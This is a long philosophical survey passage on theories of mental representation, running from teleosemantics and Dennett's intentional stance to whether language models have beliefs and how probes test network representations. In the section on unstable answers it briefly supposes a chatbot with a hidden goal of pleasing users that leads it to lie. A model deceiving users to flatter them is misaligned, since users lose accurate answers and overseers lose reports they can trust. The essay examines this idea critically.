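Karen Neander looks instead at the system that produces the frog's visual state, and concludes that the state represents "something small, dark and moving". On her view, the visual system has the function of responding to certain causes, and selection can favour a response only to something that affects the system. Nutritional value does not affect a frog's eye. The pattern of light does, but she argues that selection favoured responding to the light because this was a means of responding to the object, and not the other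 way round. Snapping at the pellet is therefore not a mistake on her view, but a frog with damage to the thalamus, a part of the brain, does misrepresent what it sees when it tries to catch an experimenter's hand or even its own legs.

Fodor argued that selection can't decide between these contents. If flies and small, dark, moving things always go together in the pond, then a frog that snaps at one snaps at the other, and both descriptions are equally good. The usual answer is that selection depends on causes, which is why hearts are for pumping and not for making a thumping sound. This answer works when one property merely accompanies the property that mattered causally. But it doesn't decide between Millikan's "food" and Neander's "small, dark, moving thing", because both properties mattered causally: the frog got food by detecting small, dark, moving things. Nicholas Agar accepts this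 and combines the two contents into "small, dark, moving food".

Identifying the consumer does not settle what a state represents. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that the muscles that turn the frog towards its prey are also consumers, and that we can describe their function as turning the frog towards food or towards small, dark, moving things. Millikan has to rely on the Normal conditions to choose between these descriptions, and those conditions may include too much. Frogs gained nothing from eating a fly that carried a fatal infection, or from eating with a hungry crow beside them, so on a strict reading the content would be "uninfected food with no crow nearby".

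The philosopher Paul Pietroski invented a case to show what is odd about saying that a state represents whatever made it beneficial. In colour-blind creatures called kimu, a mutation produces a new brain state whenever they see red. They enjoy it, so they climb a hill each morning to look at the sunrise, which happens to keep them away from predators called snorf that hunt in the valley at dawn. The mutation spreads only because it helps the kimu avoid the snorf. On Millikan's theory, the state therefore represents the absence of snorf, and the kimu have no representation of red. But if someone plants a red flag among the snorf, the kimu will walk straight into them. Millikan accepts this result and asks how else a tortoise could represent food, since it can't see nutritional value.

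The magnetic bacterium is a simpler example of the same problem. Its magnets could represent at least three things: the direction of the local magnetic field, the direction of the Earth's field, or the direction of water with less oxygen. Which of these we choose affects whether we say that Dretske's southern bacterium misrepresents when it is moved to the North Atlantic and swims up, and whether a bacterium does when someone uses a bar magnet to lead it up to its death.

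If the magnets represent the surrounding field, neither bacterium makes a mistake. If they represent the Earth's field, only the one near the bar magnet does. If they represent the direction of less oxygen, both do. Millikan chooses the third answer, because the mechanisms that move the bacterium succeed only if they take it to where there is less oxygen. Neander's approach would favour one of the first two answers, since oxygen has no effect on a magnet.

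The two kinds of content help explain different things. "Small, dark and moving" lets a biologist predict that the frog will snap at a pellet. "Frog food" explains why the snapping evolved, and why a frog that snaps only at pellets will starve. The history of selection includes both facts, but it doesn't settle which one counts as the content. *Beyond Black Dots and Nutritious Things* reports a consensus that none of the many proposed solutions is convincing, although it regards Millikan's as one of the two best. Dennett and Papineau have replied that the content of a frog's states may be indeterminate between the two. That seems acceptable for frogs but would be harder to accept for people, because a person can believe that something is small, dark and moving while denying that it is food.

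### Representations that describe and direct

A grocery list can tell a shopper what to buy or record what she has bought. When the bag and the list don't match, the mistake is in the bag if the list was instructions and in the list if it was a record. Millikan takes this example from Elizabeth Anscombe and calls the first use directive and the second descriptive. A desire is directive because its function is to help bring about what it represents. A belief is descriptive. The belief that there is an umbrella in the closet can help someone keep dry only if there is one there.

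Millikan thinks the simplest representations describe and direct at the same time. She calls them pushmi-pullyu representations, after the two-headed animal in the Doctor Dolittle books. When a hen gives her food call, the chicks run to her. The call describes, since it works only if there is food, and it directs, since its function is to bring the chicks. The chicks don't have to combine a belief about food with a desire to eat. Beliefs and desires are more advanced because neither can guide action alone, so an animal that has them also needs some ability to draw inferences.

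The honeybee's dance is one of Millikan's examples of a pushmi-pullyu representation, but bees may do a little more than obey it. A bee will ignore a dance that indicates nectar at a place where she knows from experience that there is a large body of water. Apparently she compares the dance with a map in her head. But if bees use a mark for nectar on this map only to fly to that place, Millikan would still count the mark as a pushmi-pullyu representation.

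Millikan's *The Origin of Declarative Thought* describes how perception came to be used for collecting facts, including "dead facts" with no known use. In her account, this is how humans began to understand their environment as well as use it. Someone who knows where the river floods can use that fact for purposes she hasn't thought of yet, while a chick can use a hen's food call only to find food now.

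Artiga argues in *Teleosemantics and Pushmi-Pullyu Representations* that Millikan can't separate the two kinds of representation, because if simple representations are pushmi-pullyu, the core of the theory implies that all representations are. Millikan would then need another way to explain what makes the umbrella belief more advanced than the hen's call, perhaps by how many different actions and inferences it can support.

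### Why words survive

Millikan explains language in the same way, with speakers as producers and hearers as consumers. Speakers keep using a word, and hearers keep responding to it in the usual way, because often enough the speakers get the effect they want on hearers and the hearers gain from responding. Each generation learns the pattern from the one before. For ordinary statements, the pattern continues because they often enough give hearers true beliefs. Children could never learn what sentences meant if too many of the ones they heard were false.

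This doesn't require most speakers to always be honest. A liar who says the bridge is out wants her hearer to believe something false, but the sentence keeps its public function. The lie works only because hearers normally benefit from believing such sentences. Some sentences also tell the hearer what to do. A parent who says "We don't eat peas with our fingers" describes what people do and tells the child to do the same.

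Millikan's chapter *Direct Perception Through Language* describes understanding language as "simply another form of sensory perception of the world". If A is a sign of B, and B is a sign of C, then A is also a sign of C. Someone in bed can hear from a familiar hum that the dehumidifier has come on. Rain sounds different on a roof and on snow, and for Millikan the words "It's raining" are another way for rain to sound. This would help to explain how people can think about things they have only heard of, because on her view speech lets them perceive those things.

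Philosophers in the tradition of Paul Grice hold that to understand speech, a hearer has to recognise what the speaker intends. *Why Verbal Understanding is Unlikely to be an Extended Form of Perception* criticises Millikan for replacing this recognition with perception. *Hearing it rain* praises her account of how children learn language by tracking objects, but argues that comparing language understanding with perception undermines that account.

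Suppose the driver at the bridge knows that the crew forgot to take down the sign. She still understands the sign, but she doesn't perceive a missing bridge. Millikan could compare this with a stick in water, which looks bent even to someone who knows that it is straight. But the bridge doesn't have to look missing to the driver. So the comparison with perception fits believing what we are told better than understanding it.

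### Shea's functions from learning

Shea (2013), in *Millikan's Isomorphism Requirement*, discussed the mapping rules in Millikan's theory. In *Representation in Cognitive Science* (2018), he developed a theory of his own, with a broader notion of function. An outcome is a *task function* of a system if it meets two conditions:

1. The system produces the outcome robustly, in response to a range of inputs and in a range of circumstances.
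2. Some process has stabilised the outcome, or someone designed the system to produce it.

Natural selection can stabilise an outcome, as can learning from feedback or the outcome's contribution to the individual's survival. Dretske had already held that learning can create functions. Shea also requires robustness, and covers learning, evolution and design in a single theory.

He also puts more weight on the relation between a state and the world than Millikan did in her early work. On his account, a state must have some relation to the world that the system can exploit, such as a correlation or a structural correspondence. The state represents a condition if its relation to that condition directly explains how the system achieves its task functions.

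Suppose a rat can get food by pressing a lever, but only while a lamp is on. After some training, it reliably gets the food from anywhere in its box and with either paw. One of its brain states then correlates with the lamp, the position of the experimenter's switch and the availability of food. The correlation with the lamp helps the rat only because the lamp correlates with food. The correlation with food explains the rat's success directly, so if this state alone controls the pressing, it represents that food is available. If the rat uses a state earlier in its visual processing for several tasks, that state may represent the lamp.

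Shea can therefore assign different contents to different stages of processing, which makes the choice between Millikan and Neander less stark. But he has to decide which explanation of success is direct, and for a mechanism as simple as the frog's, that may be as hard as the original question.

### Is a function enough for content?

Daniel Hutto and Erik Myin accept that evolution gives animals states that track their surroundings, but deny that these states have content. They call the problem of explaining how tracking could give rise to content the Hard Problem of Content. Smoke varies with fire but can't be false. If selection gives a state the function of varying with the presence of flies, the state can fail to perform that function, but so can a heart, and a failing heart isn't false either. On their view, a frog can target flies without representing them, and content appears only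 in creatures with social practices such as making claims.

Mann and Pain reply that the argument assumes the wrong theory. Millikan starts with how a signal's producers and users evolved together, not with a natural correlation to which a function is added. Bees evolved to dance for bees that evolved to follow, whereas nothing produces smoke for a user. What the dance is supposed to match depends on how dancing and following fit together, and would be the same even if dances correlated badly with nectar. When the nectar isn't there, the mismatch explains why the followers fail, and we wanted truth and falsity in order to explain success and failure. Mann and Pain concede that Dretske and Neander seem to combine correlation with function, so the reply does not protect every theory of this kind.

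To explain what he thought biological error lacks, John Haugeland imagined birds that avoid yellow butterflies because many of them are poisonous. A limit in the birds' vision makes them also avoid an edible kind with red and green stripes. Haugeland argued that we can't say the whole species mistakes the stripes for yellow, since normal birds of that species respond this way. He is probably right about "yellow", but on a consumer-based theory the state represents poison, because avoiding a butterfly helped only when it was poisonous. On that theory, every bird in the species is wrong about the striped butterflies, just as the vervets are usually wrong about eagles.

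Mann and Pain suspect that part of the dispute is about words, since both sides agree on how the frog works. A real disagreement remains, because Hutto and Myin also require content to present its object in a particular way. For example, Fred doesn't know that his neighbour Sam Clemens is Mark Twain. He is only mildly interested when he reads that Twain has died, but he is upset when he later hears that Clemens has died. Both beliefs are true in the same circumstances, so a theory that explains only truth conditions seems to leave out the difference between them.

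Mann and Pain answer that the difference can lie in the vehicles, the mental structures that carry content, rather than in their content. In Millikan's later work, Fred has two vehicles for keeping track of one man. One is linked to the name "Twain" and to *Huckleberry Finn*, the other to the name "Clemens" and to the face he sees on his street. Both have the same content, but only one is connected to his affection for his neighbour. If this is right, a theory of content can do without ways of presenting an object, but it can't explain by itself why Fred is upset. We also need to know which vehicle he used and what it is connected to.

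## Is a system a believer if treating it as one predicts what it does?

Dretske, Fodor and Millikan each begin with a state inside a creature and ask what gives it content, while Dennett begins with the whole creature. To find out whether the driver believes the bridge is out, he would ask how well we can predict what she does by supposing that she believes it, rather than look for a particular state in her brain.

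### Three ways to predict a chess computer

Dennett's "Intentional Systems" (1971) describes three ways to predict what a chess computer will do next. Suppose you have just attacked its queen with a knight.

From the *physical stance*, you would work out how every voltage in the circuits will change. Nobody could do this for a whole game, but it is the right stance for predicting what happens when the machine is unplugged.

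From the *design stance*, you assume that the computer works as its programmers intended. If you know that the program looks four moves ahead and counts the pieces each side has left, you can predict its move by going through the same steps yourself. You can even predict that it will blunder by taking a pawn now if doing so means losing a rook five moves later, because it doesn't look that far ahead.

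From the *intentional stance*, you assume that the computer wants to win and knows the rules and the position. You then look for its best move and predict that it will save the queen. You don't need to know anything about the program, and the same reasoning works on a different computer or a human opponent. But the reasoning assumes that the computer is rational, so you would wrongly expect it to leave the pawn alone.

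In "True Believers" (1981), Dennett claimed that anything whose behavior we can predict reliably and in great variety from the intentional stance is a believer in the fullest sense. Philosophers call views of this kind interpretationism. On such views, we must attribute beliefs and desires together, because a belief predicts behavior only in combination with a desire. A driver who believes the bridge is out turns off only because she wants to get home. If she wanted to end up in the river, the same belief would lead her to drive straight on.

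This may seem to make belief too common. We could say that a lectern wants to stay where it is and believes that it can do so by standing still, but we already knew that it would stay put. *The Intentional Stance, LLMs Edition*, an online essay written in Dennett's memory, makes the same point about a hammer. A thermostat is a harder case, and Dennett was willing to ascribe very simple beliefs to it. One reader of the essay replied that we expect quite different things from a thermostat that "wants" a warm room and a person who wants one. If so, saying that an unfamiliar system "wants" something doesn't help us predict much about it until we know which of the usual expectations hold for it.

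### Real patterns

Dennett's "Real Patterns" (1991) explains why he thought that belief talk can be true and not just convenient. In an invented example, a picture of 1,000 dots has regular black and white stripes, except that ten dots are the wrong colour. Listing the colour of every dot takes 1,000 bits. Describing the stripes and then listing the exceptions takes little more than 100, because each exception takes about 10 bits to locate. On Dennett's test, the stripes are a real pattern, even if nobody has noticed them, because a description that uses them is shorter than the full list. If each dot were as likely to be wrong as right, mentioning the stripes would save nothing, and there would be no pattern.

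Beliefs are supposed to be patterns of this kind in behaviour. In one of Dennett's examples, a human and a Martian hear a woman tell her husband on the telephone to pick up some wine on his way home with his boss. The human predicts that a car will soon arrive with two people and a bottle. The Martian, who knows all of physics, makes the same prediction by calculating the path of every particle. To the Martian, the human's success looks like magic. If the nearest shop had been closed, the particles would have taken different paths, but the car would probably still have arrived with a bottle. The Martian's calculations are correct but leave out what these different paths have in common.

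Dennett compared beliefs to centres of gravity. It is true that a bus has a centre of gravity, and that the bus tips over more easily if that centre is high, even though it is not a part anyone could remove. He also accepted that two interpreters might ascribe different beliefs to someone and predict her behaviour equally well, though they make different mistakes. In that case, he thought, there is no further fact about which beliefs she really has.

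### The coin machine that went to Panama

Dennett's "Evolution, Error, and Intentionality" (1987) applies this to the content of single states. A drinks machine in the United States goes into state Q when someone inserts a quarter. If a metal slug puts it into Q, the machine has made a mistake. Someone then ships the machine to Panama to sell drinks for quarter-balboas, which have the same size and weight as US quarters. Nothing inside the machine has changed, but Q now means that someone has inserted a quarter-balboa, and accepting a US quarter is as much a mistake as accepting a slug.

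Dennett thought that no fact about the machine settles what Q meant while the machine was in transit. In his view, the machine's current job determines what its states mean, so their meaning is unclear when the job is unclear.

Most people will accept this about a drinks machine, whose content is derived, but Dennett argued that our own content is derived too. In his thought experiment, you want to see the twenty-fifth century, so you have yourself frozen inside a robot that must look after you until then. It has to find energy, avoid danger and make plans that you could not foresee. However clever it becomes, its goals derive from yours. Biologists describe our bodies in a similar way, as vehicles that natural selection designed for the survival of our genes. Dennett concluded that if the robot's content is derived, ours is too.

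This argument shows that our content may depend on a history of selection, but not that it depends on interpretation. You could have told the robot what its goals were, but natural selection involves no interpreter. Millikan can therefore agree that our thoughts owe their content to selection and still call that content original, since nobody gave it to us by interpreting us. Dennett's stronger point is that selection often fails to settle what a state means. When a frog snaps at small, dark, moving food, the meaning of its state is unsettled in much the same way as the meaning of the coin machine's state in transit.

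### What realists about inner states want

For Fodor and Dretske, predicting someone's behaviour successfully is evidence that she has beliefs, but it doesn't make her a believer. To be one, she must have an inner state with the right content that causes her behaviour. Dretske would add that this content must help explain why the state causes what it does. A pattern that an observer finds in the behaviour afterwards can't explain this.

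Dennett's best-known example against this view also involves computer chess. A designer of one program complained that a rival program "thinks it should get its queen out early". This was true and useful to know, but no line of the rival program stated that rule. The habit resulted from many other features working together.

Fodor replied in *Psychosemantics* (1987) that a program may follow a rule without representing it, but must represent whatever it computes with. The rival program chose its moves by computing with board positions, so it needed inner states that stood for them. This reply is convincing as far as it goes. A program can tend to move its queen early without a separate inner state that represents this tendency, but it is hard to see how it could choose sensible moves in unfamiliar positions without keeping track of where the pieces are.

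Dennett would not have disputed this last point. He criticised behaviourists, and he expected scientists to find inner machinery that explains why the intentional stance works so well on people. But he didn't think the machinery had to match our beliefs one by one. He thought the Martians, if they were smart enough to reach Earth, would have beliefs and desires whatever their internal structure.

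### Comprehension in degrees

Dennett's *From Bacteria to Bach and Back* (2017) describes how much things can do without understanding what they are doing. Termites build tall, ventilated mounds that look rather like the church Antoni Gaudí designed in Barcelona. Gaudí had drawings and could give reasons for them, but no termite has a plan of the mound, even though there are good reasons for the mound's shape. Similarly, a computer can do arithmetic without knowing what arithmetic is. Dennett called this competence without comprehension.

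In Dennett's view, comprehension consists of many competences, including the ability to put a thought to new uses, notice one's own mistakes and give reasons. It therefore comes in degrees, rather than being a separate ingredient that people have and termites lack. A small child who says her father is a doctor may know that doctors help sick people but not that they need a licence. There is no particular fact that she has to learn before she understands her own sentence.

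On this view, a chatbot that can only repeat that the bridge is out would understand very little. One that can also suggest another road and point out that the flood may have closed the next crossing too would understand more. This fits the schema's demand for suitable use, but it does less to satisfy the demand that a system have states with the right content, because a critic can say that the chatbot has no such states and that more competences only improve the imitation.

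In a 2023 essay in *The Atlantic*, Dennett called programs that pass for people "counterfeit people" and wanted governments to outlaw them. He warned that even experts find it almost impossible not to take the intentional stance towards something that talks sensibly. So the fact that we can't help treating a chatbot as a believer is not evidence that it is one. To find out, we have to check how well treating it as a believer predicts what it does.

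### From useful descriptions to full minds

van Dijk, Kouwenhoven and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models*, apply the intentional stance to language models. Critics often say that the models lack "real" understanding, but van Dijk and colleagues object that the critics seldom explain what this is. We can't observe other people's mental states either. If we see someone running towards a bus stop, we suppose that she wants to catch the bus, and we can then predict that she will wave to the driver. Similarly, a user may find it helpful to ask whether a chatbot knows how to do something, or to explain an error by saying that it confused two people with the same name.

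van Dijk and colleagues add that scientists may have good reasons not to talk this way. Scientists also want their descriptions to be simple, to cover many cases and to fit with what is known about the brain, and talk of a model's beliefs may not do this. The study also mentions that a chatbot might give someone a sense of companionship. This shows where the pragmatist view differs from Dennett's. A lonely user may gain a lot from supposing that a chatbot cares about him even if the supposition predicts nothing. On Dennett's test there would then be no pattern for it to describe, so it would be useful but not true.

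Cappelen and Dever (2025), in *Going Whole Hog*, defend a much bolder conclusion, that ChatGPT is a complete linguistic and cognitive agent. *Deflating Deflationism* (2025) notes that this is unusually broad, since most writers argue for or against one mental capacity at a time. The argument starts from everyday observations. If you ask ChatGPT for the capital of France, it understands the question and answers it. Cappelen and Dever then rely on links between mental states:

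- Anything that understands questions in English knows what English words mean.
- If something can be relied on to get many different questions about a subject right, it has knowledge of that subject, and therefore beliefs about it.
- Answering is an action, so anything that answers has intentions, and therefore goals.
- Anything that can choose actions to reach its goals can reason.

They claim only that each of these links is a reasonable step to take unless there is strong evidence against it, not that it holds by definition. They also don't infer anything from how the model works inside. They argue that we learn about other people's minds without examining their neurons, so we can do the same with chatbots.

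They also deny that making mistakes shows a system has no mind. Young children make things up and give irrelevant answers, but nobody concludes that they have no thoughts. Aliens with perfect recall would be unfair to call humans mindless because we can't remember what happened 742 days ago.

The argument depends mostly on its opening observation, that ChatGPT answers questions. A pocket calculator reliably gives correct results for a great variety of sums. If that counts as answering questions, the calculator knows arithmetic, and by the remaining links it also has intentions. To avoid that conclusion, we have to deny that the calculator really answers questions, presumably because it doesn't understand them. But whether ChatGPT understands is what the sceptic is asking. The links are well supported in people, who have all these abilities together, but a machine might have some of them without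 the rest, just as a bridge engineer may know which roads are affected without being able to read the sign.

### A two-part test

In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, Goldstein and Levinstein start from existing theories of belief and desire instead of everyday observations. They ask whether a language model has internal states that represent the world, and whether it has stable dispositions to act. They think the evidence for internal representations is strong. It comes mainly from probes and interventions, and they think it satisfies the conditions that Dretske, Fodor and Millikan set for representation. They have doubts about whether the model has stable dispositions to act.

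One objection to calling a language model a believer is that it can only produce text. Goldstein and Levinstein reply that some models already control robots. Google's PaLM-E, for example, could find a bag of potato chips on a counter and pick it up. They also point out that much human action consists of typing, and that a person who could do nothing else would still have beliefs and desires.

Mei and colleagues (2024) had GPT-3 and GPT-4 play the ultimatum game, in which a proposer offers to split a sum of money and neither player gets anything if the responder refuses. After playing the responder, GPT-3 tended to offer more when it became the proposer, while GPT-4's offer stayed the same. After playing the proposer, GPT-4 tended to accept a smaller share as the responder.

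A person who had considered the game from both players' positions might well behave like this, and Goldstein and Levinstein take the results to suggest that the models can plan around other players. But a simpler explanation is possible, because the ultimatum game is a standard experiment in economics and the models' training data may include many accounts of people playing it. The experiment also doesn't show whether the models would play the same way if the rules were worded differently.

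Goldstein and Levinstein's 2024 draft relied on such games. The version published in 2026 adds coding agents, which are language models that can edit files, run programs and search the web. These agents break a large task into parts, test what they have written and try something else when a test fails. A natural way to predict what an agent will do is to ask what it believes the code does and what the user wants. Goldstein and Levinstein are cautious, though, because the goals come from the user's instructions and an agent usually starts each session with no memory of the last one. They add that its behaviour may reflect a mix of influences from pretraining, post-training and the prompt rather than one coherent set of desires.

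The first reason is weak, because an employee still has goals at work even though they come from someone else's instructions. The lack of memory matters more, although some chatbots now store notes between conversations.

Grace Helton argues that you don't have a belief unless you can change it in response to evidence. Engineers normally stop changing a model's weights before they release it, which might suggest that a chatbot can't have beliefs. Goldstein and Levinstein reply that a chatbot's activations still respond to what it reads. If you tell it that a crew has repaired a bridge, it can route you over that bridge for the rest of the conversation. On their view, a chatbot could have short-lived beliefs even if nothing in its weights counts as a lasting belief.

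### Block's machine

In 1981, the philosopher Ned Block described a machine that passes every test of conversation without thinking. Its programmers have written down every sensible conversation lasting, say, an hour. When you type something, the machine searches the list for a conversation that begins with everything said so far, and prints the next line. Block thought it had about as much intelligence as a toaster, yet from the intentional stance we could predict it as easily as we predict a person.

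An interpretationist can object that nobody could build Block's machine. There are 10⁴⁰⁰ ways to put together 100 words from a vocabulary of 10,000, and only about 10⁸⁰ atoms in the observable universe. Even if only a tiny fraction of these strings made sense, there would be too many to store in a list. So in practice, anything that converses well for an hour must do more than look up its replies. This defends the intentional stance as a source of evidence about belief, but not as a definition of belief, because Block needed only the possibility of such a machine to show that behaving intelligently differs from being intelligent.

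Another reply is that the pattern in the machine's answers is real but belongs to the programmers, who thought of every answer in advance. This is more plausible, but it makes belief depend on how the behaviour came about, as Dretske and Millikan already argued.

Language models are not machines of this kind. Millière and Buckner report that the models memorise some passages word for word, but can memorise only a limited amount and also produce text that appears nowhere in their training data. They must therefore use something more compact than a list. This doesn't establish that they have beliefs, but it removes one simple reason for being sure that they don't.

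### When the wording changes the answer

Goldstein and Levinstein consider instability the most serious threat to the claim that chatbots have beliefs and desires. Slightly rewording a question can change what a model does. Millière and Buckner give the example of models that solved advanced mathematics problems but failed variations on the old question of whether a kilogram of metal is heavier than a kilogram of feathers.

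People are inconsistent too, and a real pattern can contain errors, so what matters is how many errors there are. Suppose you ask a chatbot in 100 different ways whether a certain bridge is open. If it says no 97 times, "it believes the bridge is closed" summarizes its answers well, with three exceptions. If it says no 50 times and you can't predict which wordings will produce a no, there is no such belief to ascribe.

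Goldstein and Levinstein suggest two defenses of chatbots, both of which fall between these extremes. Each conversation might involve a separate agent, so that one agent wants to beat you at chess and another wants to write a poem. Or a chatbot might have one stable goal behind its varying answers, such as pleasing the user, in which case some of the answers are lies. The second suggestion is worth taking seriously only if it makes predictions of its own. If a chatbot mainly tells users that the bridge is open when they hope it is, the desire to please explains the variation. But a hidden goal explains nothing if researchers can invoke it after any answer.

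Newer models offer better evidence of stability than a few rounds of a game, because a coding agent working through a long task has to keep pursuing one goal through many steps and setbacks. But this only shows stability within a session, not that the agent would pursue the same goal if the user had phrased the request differently. Most of the examples of sensitivity to wording come from 2023 and 2024 models, so they are a poor guide to how much current models vary. Goldstein and Levinstein propose to measure this by putting models in the same game under many different prompts and checking whether their strategies stay the same. Until someone does this with current models, their verdict that the evidence is inconclusive seems right.

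### The system or the character?

Murray Shanahan, Kyle McDonell and Laria Reynolds suggested in "Role Play with Large Language Models" (2023) that we think of a chatbot as playing a character. They illustrated this with the game of twenty questions. A chatbot says it has thought of an object, answers your questions about it, and names an object when you give up. But if you make it generate that last reply again, it may name a different object that fits all the same answers. So the system apparently never chose an object, even though the character it was playing had one in mind.

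An interpretationist can say that the character's beliefs are real patterns for as long as they help us predict the conversation. By that standard, the chatbot in the game never believed that its object was, say, a piano, because assuming it did would not have helped anyone predict the final reply. But it may have believed that the object was smaller than a car, if every object it could have named was.

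We distinguish an actor's beliefs from his character's by what he does when the play stops. If a fire breaks out while he is playing a man who believes he is fireproof, he runs. One could test a chatbot similarly by asking it to play someone who thinks the earth is flat, then giving it a task where the earth's shape matters, such as estimating the length of a flight from Santiago to Sydney. If it uses the true shape whenever accuracy counts, whichever character it is playing, its behavior shows a pattern that belongs to the system. If its estimates change with the character, the beliefs belong only to the character. A realist would also want to look inside the network to see whether it represents the earth's true shape while its character denies it.

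## How can one test whether a trained network represents something?

Anyone who looks inside a network for a representation of the earth's shape will find only numbers, and needs some way to decide which of them, if any, represent something. Harding (2023), in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, takes conditions that most theories of content share and turns them into experiments. Millière and Buckner describe the same method, which consists of three tests:

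1. *Information.* The network's activations carry information about a feature.
2. *Use.* The network uses that information to do its task.
3. *Error.* Some of the network's mistakes happen because its activations have the wrong value for that feature.

The first test reflects the idea, central to Dretske's and Fodor's theories, that a state represents something it regularly occurs with, though it doesn't require the certainty of Dretske's 1981 definition. The second reflects Millikan's emphasis on consumers. The third is included because a representation must be capable of being wrong.

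### Singular or plural?

One of Harding's examples is the sentence "The man with the children ___ at us". A language model should assign a higher probability to "waves" than to "wave", because the subject, "man", is singular. A model that matched the verb to the nearest noun, "children", would get this wrong. If a model gets this sentence and most others like it right, does it represent the subject as singular?

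To test for information, researchers collect thousands of sentences and label each subject as singular or plural. They run the sentences through the model, record the activations at one layer, and train a probe to predict the label from those activations. Then they try the probe on new sentences.

The probe's loss shows how much information there is. If half the subjects are singular and half plural, the uncertainty about a subject's number, H(Z), is 1 bit. The information that the activations A carry about Z is the amount by which they reduce this uncertainty:

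*I(Z; A) = H(Z) − H(Z | A)*

A probe's average loss cannot be lower than H(Z | A), the uncertainty about the label Z that remains once the activations A are known. If a probe always gives the correct label a probability of 0.9, its loss is log₂(1/0.9), or about 0.15 bits. The activations therefore carry at least 0.85 bits about the subject's number.

A probe can score well even if the model never uses the information. The score may not even reveal much about the model, since activations preserve nearly everything about the input and a powerful probe could compute the subject's number itself. Researchers therefore prefer small linear probes, which only multiply the activations by fixed weights and add them up. They can also give every word a random label and check that a probe of the same design can't learn those labels, since it could do so only by memorising them. Yonatan Belinkov's survey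 *Probing Classifiers* (2021) points out that a probe's score depends on the choice of probe and test sentences as well as on the model. For the same reason, one probe's failure is weak evidence that the information is absent, because another might succeed.

To test for use, researchers remove the information and see what happens to the verbs. A linear probe reads the subject's number along one direction in the space of possible activations. If **u** is a vector of length 1 in that direction, the researchers can delete the part of the activations **a** that lies along it:

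***a′** = **a** − (**a** · **u**)**u***

Researchers train a second probe on what is left, delete its direction too, and continue until no linear probe does better than guessing. If the model used the deleted information, it should now choose badly between singular and plural verbs. For example, if it used to give "waves" a probability of 99% and "wave" 1%, it should now give them roughly equal probabilities. If it starts to prefer a different tense instead, the deletion has damaged something else. Millière and Buckner cite an experiment of this kind by Lasri and colleagues (2022), in which erasing information about number made a model worse at matching verbs to subjects.

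The deletion can mislead in both directions. If the model then gets verbs wrong, the reason may be that the deletion also removed other information it needs, such as which noun is the subject. Harding suggests training probes for other features and checking that their predictions hardly change, although nobody can check every feature. If the verbs stay correct, the model may still have been using the deleted information. Later layers might recover it, as a non-linear probe sometimes can. The model may also have a second way of getting the verb right. Yetman (2025), in *Representation in large language models*, compares this to a house set on fire by burning grease and lightning at the same moment, where both are causes but preventing only one would not have saved the house.

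The error test starts with a sentence that the model gets wrong, such as "The man with the children wave at us". The model's activations may have had the value for a plural subject, or they may have had the right value and something went wrong later. If the probe reads "plural", researchers can shift the activations along **u** until it reads "singular", change nothing else, and let the model continue. If the model now writes "waves", this is good evidence that the wrong value caused the wrong verb. If the probe read "singular" from the start, researchers should look for the cause elsewhere.

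The correction might still work only because, in a layer close to the output, moving along **u** makes verbs ending in "s" more likely, whatever the subject. One can test this by checking whether the same shift also turns a later "themselves" into "himself". This test fits Yetman's complaint that Harding ties each representation to a single task. A map of Toronto helps its owner get between any two parts of the city, and we would similarly expect a representation of the subject's number to be useful for more than one verb.

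### What the tests can't supply

A shower valve would also pass the three tests. Its position carries information about how far someone has turned the handle. If we disconnect the valve, the handle no longer affects the water. If the water is cold because the valve has stuck, moving the valve warms the water. But few people would say that the stuck valve was wrong about the handle's position.

Millière and Buckner point out that, in general, the tests can't distinguish a representation from a state that merely passes on a cause. In the experiment on verbs, the researchers counted "wave" as a mistake because they know English. Harding builds such a standard into her account by stipulating a task and a measure of how well the model does it, so a state is wrong only relative to that task. This is enough to explain and correct a model's mistakes, which is one of her main aims. To say that the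 state would be wrong whatever the task, we need a theory of function on which training gave it the function of tracking grammatical number, or a theory like Dennett's, on which the best interpretation of the system determines what counts as a mistake.

The tests may also fail to settle what a state represents. Most plural subjects refer to several things, so a state that carries information about grammatical number also carries information about how many things there are. Sentences in which grammatical number and quantity differ can help. "Scissors" takes a plural verb even when there is only one pair, so if the state has its plural value for one pair of scissors, it tracks grammar rather than quantity. But researchers can only separate features they have thought of. Harding accepts that when two features can't be separated, there may be no fact about which one the activations represent.

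### Truth probes and the word "not"

Networks often learn a substitute for the feature researchers had in mind. BERT, an early language model from Google, did well on tests of whether one sentence follows from another. R. Thomas McCoy and colleagues showed in 2019 that it relied partly on the shortcut of answering "yes" whenever the second sentence used only words from the first. By that rule, "The engineer warned the driver" implies "The driver warned the engineer".

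A probe can also learn a substitute for the property it is meant to detect. In *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, Levinstein and Herrmann (2023) tested probes that were supposed to read from a model's activations whether a statement was true, using Meta's 30-billion-parameter LLaMA model and six sets of true and false statements. The probes were right between 72% and 97% of the time on statements like the ones they had trained on, but their accuracy fell sharply on negated versions, in some cases to below chance. Adding negated statements from other sets to the training didn't solve the problem. Levinstein and Herrmann concluded that the probes had probably found something that goes along with truth in simple statements, such as being the kind of sentence that appears in an encyclopedia.

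If the probes had found nothing, they would have scored about 50%, so a score below chance needs an explanation. *Truth is Universal* (2024) offers one. It reports that true and false statements differ along two directions in a model's activations. One always points from false to true, while the other reverses when the statement contains a negation:

| Statement | First direction | Second direction |
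|---|---|---|
| "Paris is in France" (true) | + | + |
| "Paris is in Spain" (false) | − | − |
| "Paris is not in Spain" (true) | + | − |
| "Paris is not in France" (false) | − | + |

In the first two rows, both directions separate truth from falsehood perfectly, so training a probe only on such statements won't favor the first direction over the second. If the probe relies mostly on the second, it will get negated statements backwards. A method that finds both directions can use the one that doesn't reverse, and *Truth is Universal* reports 94% accuracy on simple statements.

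*Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) questions Levinstein and Herrmann's conclusion and proposes that success with negation depends more on the language model than on the probe. It tests this by comparing Llama models with 7 billion to 70 billion parameters. If this is right, the 2023 failure reflects the fairly early model that was studied and is not a reason to expect newer models to fail too.

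Even the first direction might represent what most people write rather than what is true. The two usually agree on questions like where Paris is, so telling them apart would require testing false statements that many people repeat. Yetman answers this kind of worry by arguing that a state can carry information about one thing by way of another. Cells in the first visual area of the brain respond to patterns of light on the retina, but the rest of the brain uses their activity as information about objects. This is a good reply if the rest of the language model uses the state as a guide to truth, but a probe can't show whether it does.

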